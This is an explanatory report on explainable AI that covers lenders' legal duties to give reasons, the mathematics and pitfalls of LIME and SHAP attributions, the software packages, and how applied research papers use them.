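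A lender could therefore use SHAP to pick the reasons and then state them in words, but a list of scores is not an adequate notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that lenders cannot use a model too complex to yield specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders cannot choose the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if it does not reflect the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, under new leadership. Whether or not these two circulars still stand, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons and has no exemption for complex models.

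### Definitions without legal force

NIST, the American standards agency, is one of two standards bodies that have tried to define explanation for any AI system. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), published in 2021, defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. This definition sets no standard of quality, so even a wrong list of SHAP scores would count. Separate principles require that the intended audience understand the explanation and that it correctly reflect why the system produced its output. NIST also wants a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. SHAP scores might be understandable to a data scientist, but somebody would still have to test their accuracy, and the scores don't indicate when an input is outside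 the model's competence.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification, matches explanation methods to the needs of different groups, including developers, policymakers and users. It builds on a 2022 ISO vocabulary, which defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. A ranked and labelled list of SHAP scores fits this definition better than it fits the European rules, provided readers understand the baseline and the scores identify the right factors. Neither document requires lenders to give rejected applicants any information.

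### Did funding or law cause the growth?

The number of XAI papers at leading conferences rose from 2016, when DARPA issued its call and the EU adopted the GDPR, and jumped in 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. This timing is consistent with funders and the law creating demand for explanations. But deep learning was spreading in the same years, and LIME and SHAP had just appeared, so the timing alone is not enough to separate these causes.

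Older laws suggest that legal duties alone did not cause the field's growth. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 already gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions, and the American duty to give reasons is older still, but neither led to comparable growth. Legal duties may have begun to affect research only when lenders and others considered using models whose logic they could not state. In that case, the growth would have come from the combination of the law and deep learning.

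Paper introductions are weak evidence, because authors have a reason to present their subject as legally important and can also get the history wrong. Afroogh and colleagues write that DARPA's programme funded techniques like LIME and Grad-CAM, which highlights parts of an image. Both were public in 2016, before the programme's teams began work in May 2017, so the programme cannot have paid for their invention. Gunning and Aha list LIME among the earlier research that made the programme look promising.

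Practitioners seldom report the law as their motive. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, and only three (8.8 percent) named regulatory compliance as a goal. The survey doesn't rule out an indirect influence, since a law can affect which projects a company or university pays for even when the researchers don't have compliance in mind.

The best evidence that the law influenced the field is the development of counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed in a 2017 paper with the GDPR in its title. Such explanations do not require companies to reveal the inner workings of their models. A dispute about the law led directly to this technique, and computer scientists then developed it further, but the technique accounts for only a small part of the field.

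DARPA's programme funded 12 teams, whose research involved thousands of study participants. This funding cannot directly explain most of the growth, because the programme ended in 2021 and the literature kept growing quickly afterwards. People who trained on the programme may have continued the work elsewhere. To measure that indirect effect, researchers would have to trace the teams' later papers and compare the field's growth with that of similar fields that had no such programme.

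DARPA may have had more influence on the field's name. Gunning and Aha explain that the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" to emphasise human understanding and the psychology of explanation. Authors came to prefer "explainable" to "interpretable" only after the programme started. If the programme helped spread the term, part of the growth in searches for it reflects DARPA's choice of words.

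## How LIME and SHAP score the features of an input

The papers that introduced LIME and SHAP are the computer-science papers that XAI researchers in computer science cite most, according to Jacovi's data to the end of 2022. In their general form, both methods are model-agnostic. They change the input, record how the model's output changes, and use those changes to score each feature. They differ in which changed inputs they use and how much weight they give each one, and these choices can alter the size of a feature's score and even its sign.

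### LIME fits a simple model around one input

LIME first represents the input in terms a person can understand. For a text, Ribeiro and colleagues use a row of ones and zeros that records which words are present, even if the classifier works with something less readable. They divide an image into patches of similar pixels and mark each patch with a one if it is intact or a zero if it is grey. The input to be explained is then a row of ones.

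LIME makes altered copies of the input by switching some of the ones to zero at random. It runs the model on each copy and gives the copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original, z is the copy, D is a measure of distance, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

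where f is the black box and z′ is the copy's row of ones and zeros. The sum is the squared error of the linear model, with nearby copies counting most. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for models with at most K features and to infinity for all others, so users never see more than K words or patches. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select K with the lasso, a regression method that sets weak weights to zero, and refit those K by least squares. The weights of g are the explanation.

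The LIME paper gives the example of a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The words LIME scored highly for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy on held-out data.

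LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no set of patches can express the reason. A linear model will also fit poorly if the classifier's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can at least measure how well the linear model fits, because its error on the altered copies is available with every explanation.

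### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

Suppose a model's score rises by one point per year of age up to 40 and falls by one point per year after that, and LIME is used to explain the score of a 36-year-old applicant. If only ages from 33 to 39 carry weight in the fit, the fitted line rises by one point per year, so being older appears to raise her score. If all ages from 20 to 80 carry equal weight, the line falls by about half a point per year, so being older appears to lower her score, even though the model and the applicant are the same. As the neighbourhood widens from the first range to the second, the slope must pass through zero, so at some width LIME would show age as having no effect. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, warns that an unlucky choice of width can remove an important feature from the explanation in this way.

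*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a step that the standard software adds for tables. The software splits each numeric feature into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training data. For every altered copy, it picks a range at random for each feature, draws a value from that range, and records a one if the applicant's own value falls in the same range. The scores therefore refer to statements such as "debt is between $10,000 and $20,000". Two applicants in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from random noise, while someone just across a boundary can get a completely different one. The software also draws each feature separately, so it ignores any correlation between features.

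With these ranges, a copy's weight depends only on k, the number of features that have left the applicant's range:

π = exp(−k / 2ν²)

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as ν = √(0.75d) for d features. A copy that differs from the applicant in every feature then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, about half that of a copy that differs in none. So by default, a "local" explanation draws on most of the data's range. If the width grows without limit, each score becomes proportional to the average output when the feature is in the applicant's range minus the average output overall.

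Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that, with enough samples, LIME's scores for a linear model are proportional to the model's own weights, and features that a model doesn't use get a score of zero. These results are reassuring, but they are only a minimum requirement for trusting LIME on models that people can't read directly. For models built from rectangular regions, such as decision trees, Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts.

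Experiments confirm that the width matters on real data. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, switched off the division into ranges and explained a random forest trained on measurements of wines. Changing the width could drastically change the explanation, and at a width of 0.1 every score was zero. A likely reason is that almost all the copies then have negligible weight, so the regression's penalty on large coefficients shrinks the scores to zero. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that narrower kernels make the linear model fit better but make the scores vary more between runs, because fewer copies effectively determine them.

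There is no generally accepted rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that a sharply curved model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but that users of a black box seldom know how curved it is. As a result, researchers' settings differ widely. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 altered copies per explanation and a width of 0.1, whereas the default in Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis is 5,000 copies. Gaudel et al. got only zeros at a width of 0.1, but they used different software, so the scores in the 2026 study were not necessarily zero. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of respondents named unclear parameter choices as a difficulty with explanation methods.

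Many variants of LIME are meant to fix these problems by choosing the copies or the simple model differently. *ABLE* (2025) fits its linear model to pairs of nearly identical inputs that the original model classifies differently, so that the explanation describes the boundary between the two classes. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a more flexible tree. These fixes can conflict; for example, making explanations more local can make them slower to compute, according to the review *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

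### Dividing a prediction by the Shapley value

SHAP does not require choosing a width because it uses the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing credit among the members of a team when each member's contribution depends on who is already there. SHAP treats the features as the team members.

For example, a loan model might predict a 30 percent chance of approval with no information about the applicant. The prediction is 50 percent given only her high income, 40 percent given only her steady employment, and 90 percent given both. Income adds 20 points if it is included first, from 30 to 50, and 50 points if it is included second, from 40 to 90. Its Shapley value is the average, 35 points. Employment adds 10 points if it is included first and 40 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is 25. The two scores add up to 60, the full rise from 30 to 90.

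For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i is added to S.

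Shapley proved that only one rule meets four requirements. The scores must add up to the total. Two members who add the same amount to every group must get equal scores, and a member who never adds anything must get zero. If two games are added together, each member's scores must add up too. In the loan example, income alone adds 20 points, employment alone adds 10, and the other 30 appear only when both are present. Because of the equal-scores requirement, the Shapley value gives each feature 15 of those 30 points. This even split comes from a convention about fair division, not from anything inside the loan model.

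Lundberg and Lee derive the same rule from a different set of requirements. "Local accuracy" means that the scores add up to the output, and "missingness" means that an absent feature gets no credit. "Consistency" means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present.

Older scores for decision trees break the last requirement, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They compare two small models of disease risk. The first returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, so its average over the four equally common combinations of symptoms is 20. The second adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more. The older Saabas method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits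 each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. It gives cough 40 points in the first model but only 25 in the second, because the second tree splits on cough first. The Shapley value of cough instead rises from 30 to 35.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the first model's 60-point rise between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what the Shapley value gives. This shows that people find the rule natural, which supports the plausibility of the scores but is not evidence about their faithfulness.

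### From Shapley values to SHAP

Before anyone can apply the formula to a model, v(S) needs a meaning, since most models cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over cases that share the applicant's known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The explanation then has the additive form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it isn't, and φ₀ is the average output with no features known. In the loan example g = 30 + 35z′₁ + 25z′₂. This gives the right answer when both features are known (90) and when neither is (30). For income alone it gives 65, although the model's actual value is 50. An additive formula has no room for the 30 points that need both features, so readers should not use SHAP scores to predict what happens when only some features change.

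The formula also takes a lot of computation. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, so 20 features require about a million values of v and 30 require more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, estimates the scores from a sample of sets. It uses LIME's regression, which already fits an additive formula to the model's outputs for altered inputs and should produce Shapley values if given the right weights.

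In the loan example, suppose LIME gives the full application a weight of 1, each case with one feature missing a weight of 0.5, and the case with both missing a weight of 0.25. With no complexity penalty, the best fit scores income at 40 and employment at 30, with a starting value of about 17. Together these add up to 87 instead of 90, and the two scores add up to a rise of 70 points when the real rise was 60. If the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach 50 and 40, the amounts by which approval falls when either feature alone is removed. These numbers are meaningful, but they overlap, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

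Kernel SHAP drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's weights with

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where s is the number of known features and C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. At s = 0 and s = n the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the output exactly when no features are known and when all are. In the loan example this fixes the two ends at 30 and 90. The best remaining fit misses both middle cases by 15 points, and the scores are 35 and 25. With four features, each set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and each set of two gets 0.125. Small sets therefore count as much as large ones, because they show what a feature does by itself, while large sets show what it does in company. LIME gives small sets the least weight because they are furthest from the original input.

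Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores with a single regression on one sample, so it needs fewer runs of the model than estimating each score separately. The scores are still estimates and vary with the sets of features sampled.

### Why decision trees are a special case

Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, which calculates the scores for tree models without sampling. It applies to random forests and to gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds the output. To find v(S) for one tree, TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch at every split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of the training data that went each way.

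Doing this separately for every set of features takes time proportional to T·L·2ᴹ for T trees with up to L leaves and M features. But whether an input reaches a particular leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. In a tree ten splits deep, that is at most ten features, even if the model has a hundred. The Shapley formula also weights each set by its size, regardless of which features are in it, so TreeSHAP doesn't need to list the sets. As it moves down a path, it keeps a running total for each possible set size and updates these totals at every split. If a path splits twice on the same feature, TreeSHAP first undoes the earlier update so that the feature isn't counted twice.

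The running time falls to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the trees. For M = 100 and D = 10, this replaces a factor of about 10³⁰ with a factor of 100. Shapley values add up across models, so the scores for a forest are the sums or averages of its trees' scores. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

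The same speed made it practical to compute their SHAP interaction values, which split each score into a part that a feature contributes alone and parts it shares with each other feature. In the loan example, income's 35 points consist of 20 of its own and 15 shared with employment, and employment's 25 consist of 10 of its own and 15 shared with income. An applicant would learn from this breakdown that half of the 60-point rise depended on having both, which the two scores alone don't show.

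### What should replace an absent feature?

Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over cases that resemble the applicant in the known features. Such averages are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee suggest treating the features as independent and filling in the absent ones from the whole dataset. The two procedures give the same results if the features are independent but can differ otherwise, and researchers disagree about which is right.

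*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the simplest case. A model has two features but uses only feature 1, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Feature 2 is a copy of feature 1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Average output, independent filling | Average output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
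| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of feature 1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of feature 2** | **0** | **0.25** |

Only the third row differs. With independent filling, setting feature 2 to 1 doesn't affect how feature 1 is filled, so the average output stays at 0.5. With conditional filling, feature 1 must also be 1, so the average rises to 1. Independent filling gives interventional Shapley values, and conditional filling gives conditional Shapley values, which some authors call observational.

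Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. They say an explanation of a program should describe what happens to its output when someone sets one of the inputs. Setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the facts they represent are related, so the absent features should keep their ordinary distribution. The conditional version gives feature 2 half of the credit although changing it could never affect the output. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was the correct method, and attempts to approximate their original definition more closely made SHAP worse.

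Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that independent filling creates inputs that could never occur. In the copied-feature example, it runs the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0). With real data, it might combine one person's height with another's weight, or the top half of one handwritten digit with the bottom half of another. The training data didn't include such inputs, so the model's output on them may be meaningless, but the scores still depend on it.

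The test used artificial data for which the right explanation was known. Each case had 20 readings of the same hidden quantity, and in 1 percent of cases the first five readings contradicted the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100 percent accuracy, so the first five features should have received the five highest scores. The interventional version got this wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when the readings had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors. The interventional version fails because filling in readings from other cases creates contradictions, and the model then detects outliers where there were none. The same mechanism applies to ordinary data, but the error rates do not carry over, because the features in this test depend on one another much more strongly than in most tables.

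In a second experiment, on hidden bias, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction in 98.5 percent of cases, evidently because other features contain much of the same information. The retrained network's interventional score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores. The zero is correct for an auditor who wants to know whether the network uses the entry for sex, but would mislead one who wants to know whether its decisions still vary with sex.

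*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a case that is harder to defend, in which researchers built models that relied solely on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones. Interventional scores gave race no credit, although it determined the decision for every real person. The interventional version fails at its own task in this case because its scores reflect how the model treats inputs that no applicant would submit.

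Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. To test which one better explains the model, they used a model that predicted default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then moved up to ten of them to their average values, one by one. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to the average. The test confirms that these scores measure what the model does, but not that an applicant could make the changes.

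Their second purpose was to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random as causes and simulated a response from them. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores. The model had been fitted with the lasso, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, and conditional scores gave the omitted genes some credit. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes to test, but another remedy is to fit the model with the elastic net, a different regression method that made the model itself spread its weights across correlated genes.

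The choice therefore depends on whether the explanation is about the model or about the data the model learned from. For a refused loan, the interventional version seems the better fit, because the American rule requires lenders to name factors they actually considered. In the copied-feature example, a notice that cited feature 2 would give a false reason. The conditional version is better for finding which variables carry information about an outcome. It can also score a feature that the model never receives. When Chen and colleagues explained a model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index, the conditional version still gave the index credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. This could help an auditor look for stand-ins for a forbidden feature, as long as she knows that a positive score does not mean the model uses that feature.

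A third proposal, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting feature 2 changes nothing else, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 also changes feature 1, and both scores are 0.25. The method distinguishes direct from indirect effects, but users must already know which feature causes which.

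The choice is not always obvious from the software. TreeSHAP comes in two versions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they give different scores whenever features correlate. The interventional version fills in absent features from a reference dataset. The original version instead weights the branches at each split by the share of training examples that followed them. Lundberg and colleagues present this as an estimate of the conditional average, but Frye and colleagues found that the results were closer to the interventional ones. The copied-feature example shows why. If a tree splits only on feature 1, the algorithm cannot use feature 2 to infer feature 1, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.

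### A difficulty that remains with independent features

Independence removes the disagreement over absent features, but *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) argues that the scores can mislead even then. The paper considers models that use different features in different regions of the input space. Suppose a lender's model looks only at salary for employees and only at profit for the self-employed, and approves anyone whose relevant figure is high. Half of applicants are employees. Salary and profit are independent, and each is equally likely to be high or low.

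The model approves an employee who has a high salary and a high profit from a small side business. Her scores are 0.375 for salary, 0.125 for profit and 0 for employment status. Yet the model did not use her profit, and her status determined which of the two figures it used. Profit gets credit because, in half of the possible orders, it is revealed before her status, when it could still affect the result. Status gets zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel out.

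Amoukou and Brunel conclude that Shapley values are only partly local, and they show that LIME has a similar problem. SHAP's scores can be defended as a coherent measure of how much each fact changes the expected decision, averaged over all orders of learning the facts, but they do not show what the model used for this applicant. Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same features matter and gives each input the importance scores of its group. Most of their results concern models made of linear pieces, and they advise caution in applying the results to other models.

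### Faster estimates, interactions and text

Both methods spend most of their time running the model, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from fewer runs. *Green LIME* borrows from the statistical design of experiments, which picks the most informative trials in advance, because many of LIME's random copies end up with almost no weight. For Kernel SHAP, Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter presented Leverage SHAP in 2025, which favours the sets that most influence the regression. They proved that it reaches a given accuracy with a number of model runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. R-LOCO does most of its computation before any explanation is requested. On a dataset of Californian houses, Amoukou and Brunel report 33.5 seconds for preparation and 0.03 seconds for the explanations, against 20.7 seconds for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME. The total is longer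 than SHAP's, so R-LOCO saves time only when users need many explanations of the same model. For neural networks, faster versions of SHAP use the network's internals. GradientSHAP, for example, averages integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, over many baselines.

Text makes the problem harder because every word can be a feature. A passage of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, and each run of a large language model is slow. Word scores also don't show how words combine. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "not terrible" at 0.3, "terrible" at −0.8, "not" at −0.1 and an empty text at 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 for "not" and −0.2 for "terrible". They correctly add up to 0.3, but a reader could think the model treats "not" as positive by itself, when it rates the word slightly negative.

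Justin Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues addressed both problems in 2025 with SPEX, which scores groups of words as well as single words. It assumes that only a few of the possible groups matter and uses signal-processing techniques to find them without testing every combination. They report that it can handle inputs with about 1,000 features, and that on long inputs it was up to 20 percent better than methods that score words singly at predicting the model's response to texts with missing words. A follow-up, ProxySPEX, trains a set of decision trees to imitate those responses, then reads the important groups from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX. These tests use texts with words removed, which are often ungrammatical, so Frye and colleagues' objection about impossible inputs applies to language models too.

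## How ready-made software spread SHAP and LIME

A researcher can report SHAP scores without programming the Shapley formula, because a free software package calculates the scores and draws the charts. LIME has a package too. With either one, someone writing a paper on heart disease or crop yields can add an explanation of the model in an afternoon.

### What the packages do

Python programmers can install the SHAP package from PyPI, a public software repository that also hosts some examples of its use. One example trains a model of Californian house prices, then sets up the explainer, calculates the scores and draws a chart with one line of code each. The same three lines work for several popular kinds of tree model and for many language models. The package also includes Kernel SHAP, which is slower but works for any other model.

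Researchers can put the charts straight into a paper. A waterfall plot shows how each feature moves one prediction up or down from the baseline. A beeswarm plot covers a whole dataset, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for every case. The dot's position shows the SHAP score, and its colour shows the feature's value. In the housing example, the plot shows at a glance that higher local incomes raise the predicted price. A dependence plot charts one feature's SHAP scores against its values.

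SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list 20 versions from 2018, starting with 0.19.1 on 28 June, and another 14 by 9 October 2019. In those 15 months the developers added working explainers for neural networks, rewrote the one for tree models and extended it to more of the libraries used to train such models. The package was therefore ready for general use at about the time the literature began to grow quickly. Development has continued, and the notes for the May 2026 version list 32 first-time contributors. LIME's Python package has had no update since June 2020, according to DepScope's *lime*, which rates the package's upkeep. A separate version, also called *lime*, is available for R, a programming language popular with statisticians.

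The software also makes choices that users may not notice. SHAP scores depend on the background data that fill in absent features, and the package sometimes uses only a sample of the data it receives. The May 2026 version added a log message for when this happens. An error in the package can also affect many papers at once. In March 2025 the developers fixed an error that had produced wrong SHAP values for some tree models with missing data when used with newer versions of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. Readers can't tell whether such an error affected a paper unless the paper lists the software versions used.

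### Downloads

ClickHouse's download statistics page for *shap* recorded 7.5 million downloads in one month in the spring of 2025 and 301 million in total. A ranking of Python packages listed 12.3 million downloads of *shap* over 30 days in May 2026. If the two sites count in the same way, monthly downloads rose by about 64 percent in a year. DepScope lists 112,705 LIME downloads a week, or roughly 480,000 a month, so people and programs download SHAP about 25 times as often. An older count in code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* is similar, at 371,995 LIME downloads in a month.

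These figures are a poor measure of the number of users. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* warns that download counts may include automated testing and copies made by mirror sites. A company that reinstalls its software for every test can add thousands of downloads without anyone looking at a SHAP score. Twelve million downloads a month also can't correspond to papers, since the largest count of XAI papers, over all years, is about 18,000. Comparing the packages is more useful, because automated traffic inflates both counts, though perhaps not equally.

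### SHAP's share of applied papers

Reviews of single fields come closer to measuring research use. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (February 2026) covers 65 studies that relate habits such as diet and exercise to health. Twenty-two used an XAI method (SHAP in 21, LIME in one), and use rose markedly in 2025. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024) found 285 papers published up to 2023, with a marked increase from 2021. Model-agnostic methods accounted for 57.9 percent, and SHAP was the most popular method overall. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), on predicting start-up success, calls SHAP the new mainstream technique, though many studies in that field still use older measures and others include no explanations.

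*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a similarly high share of SHAP use among papers that use XAI to form scientific hypotheses. The researchers retrieved 1,151 articles from Scopus, used language models to reduce them to 111, and read those. Of the 56 papers they confirmed as relevant, 39 (70 percent) used SHAP. But "SHAP" was one of the search terms, so the 70 percent probably overstates its share.

In some fields, researchers use other explanation methods more often than SHAP. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review of 121 studies, found an XAI method in 61. Forty-five used feature-importance rankings, nine used SHAP and one used LIME. Such rankings often come with the software that trains the model, so they take even less work than SHAP. This suggests that researchers often use whichever explanation is easiest to get. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software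 Engineering* (Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023) examined 24 studies and similarly found that most explanations came from the model itself, for instance from its coefficients. LIME was among the most common of the separate methods.

Adoption also depends on the type of data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies (18.8 percent) used any XAI method. The most common were Grad-CAM (an image method), SHAP and LIME. The SHAP package is free and can explain image classifiers, but its availability evidently did not lead most of these researchers to include explanations.

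SHAP suits tables with named columns best, because a score for "age" means more to a reader than a score for one pixel. Many fields outside computer science have data of this kind. In finance, *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI* (Rejeb, Rejeb and Treiblmaier, 2026) maps 90 articles, the largest group of which deals with credit risk and financial decisions. It also identifies a gradual move towards designing explainability into financial models from the start, which would reduce the need for post hoc packages.

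### Why researchers choose a method

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 people to describe a recent project that involved an explainability method. Nine had used only interpretable models, and the main results exclude them. Among the other 34 people, 24 (70.6 percent) had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. Respondents could give more than one reason for their choice of method. Eighteen (52.9 percent) said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1 percent) said it was popular, and only ten (29.4 percent) said rigorous research supported it.

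Fifteen respondents (44.1 percent) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Twelve had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked correctness at all. Five of those eight expected the explanations to be right because they matched what they already believed, which shows that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model.

Even so, 26 of the 34 (76.5 percent) found the methods at least moderately helpful. The two results are compatible, because a chart can help a developer find a mislabelled column even if its other scores are inaccurate. But Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

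The survey had only 34 respondents, so even if they had been a random sample, the share who used feature attribution could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 83 percent. Most were academics (24 of 34), and about two-thirds of those who gave a research area worked in computer science or a related field. Fewer than a tenth worked in healthcare. The survey is better evidence about people who know the field than about the clinicians and geologists who install SHAP for a single paper. There is little reason to expect those users to check their explanations more carefully than the respondents do.

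### A typical study: predicting live births

In clinical papers that use SHAP, researchers tend to train several models, keep the one that predicts best and run SHAP on it. *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification* gives the usual reason: to answer the criticism that such models are black boxes and to increase clinicians' trust. It includes SHAP summary plots for the whole dataset, dependence plots for the main features and LIME for individual patients. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, uses nearly the same charts, with waterfall and force plots for three patients. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a 2026 guide for authors, encourages this approach by recommending SHAP or LIME once the best model has been chosen. It cites the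 TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline as requiring transparent explanation.

*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, also from 2026, describes a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will eventually lead to a live birth. The model used eight predictors, and those with high SHAP importance included the woman's age and the quality of the embryos. The predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies well. When a predicted chance of 30 to 40 percent was the threshold for a decision, the benefit of correct decisions outweighed the harm of wrong ones (a positive net benefit).

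The researchers concluded that clinics wanting to make this prediction can concentrate on collecting data for the eight predictors. That conclusion is about the model, so SHAP is relevant evidence for it. The researchers also state that the scores measure association within the model, and that a high score for embryo quality does not show that improving the embryos would raise the chance of a birth.

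They also suggest using the scores to counsel patients, for example an older woman with high-quality embryos. This is riskier, because a patient who hears that her age lowered her chances by a certain amount will probably take it as a fact about her body. If age reduces the chance of a birth partly by reducing embryo quality, and the model receives both, the score for embryo quality may include that part of age's effect. The score for age then covers only the rest, and a doctor who read it as the full effect would underestimate how much age matters, even if the model's prediction was accurate.

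Other papers make claims about the disease. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits an earlier SHAP analysis with revealing a "non-linear dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and coronary heart disease. A SHAP dependence plot shows how a model's predicted risk changes with measured exposure. Smoking raises both cadmium levels in the body and the risk of heart disease, so a model without data on smoking could produce such a curve even if cadmium were harmless. The guidance in *Ten key considerations* also presents SHAP as a source of clinical insight. Its example is a model for intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which sedative use was among the most influential predictors. Doctors sedate very ill patients, so sedative use may only indicate how ill a patient already was.

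*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, warns that its influential predictors may be markers of severe disease. But *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (2026) observes that medical authors often describe important features as causes of disease, sometimes without noticing. Researchers who want to study causes can use other methods, but these require assumptions that a software package cannot supply. *Decoding the genomic symphony* describes causal machine learning, in which researchers first state which variables they think affect which, then define the effect they want to estimate and adjust for factors that could distort it.

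### How much of the growth is use?

Nauta and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues both found that papers developing explanation methods dominate the leading computer-science conferences. Applied papers appear mostly in the journals of other fields, and their numbers rose later. The number of XAI papers at the conferences jumped in 2018, while the marked rise came in 2021 in Earth system science and in 2025 in research on healthy lifestyles. This order is consistent with computer scientists developing the methods and researchers elsewhere adopting them once the software was easy to use.

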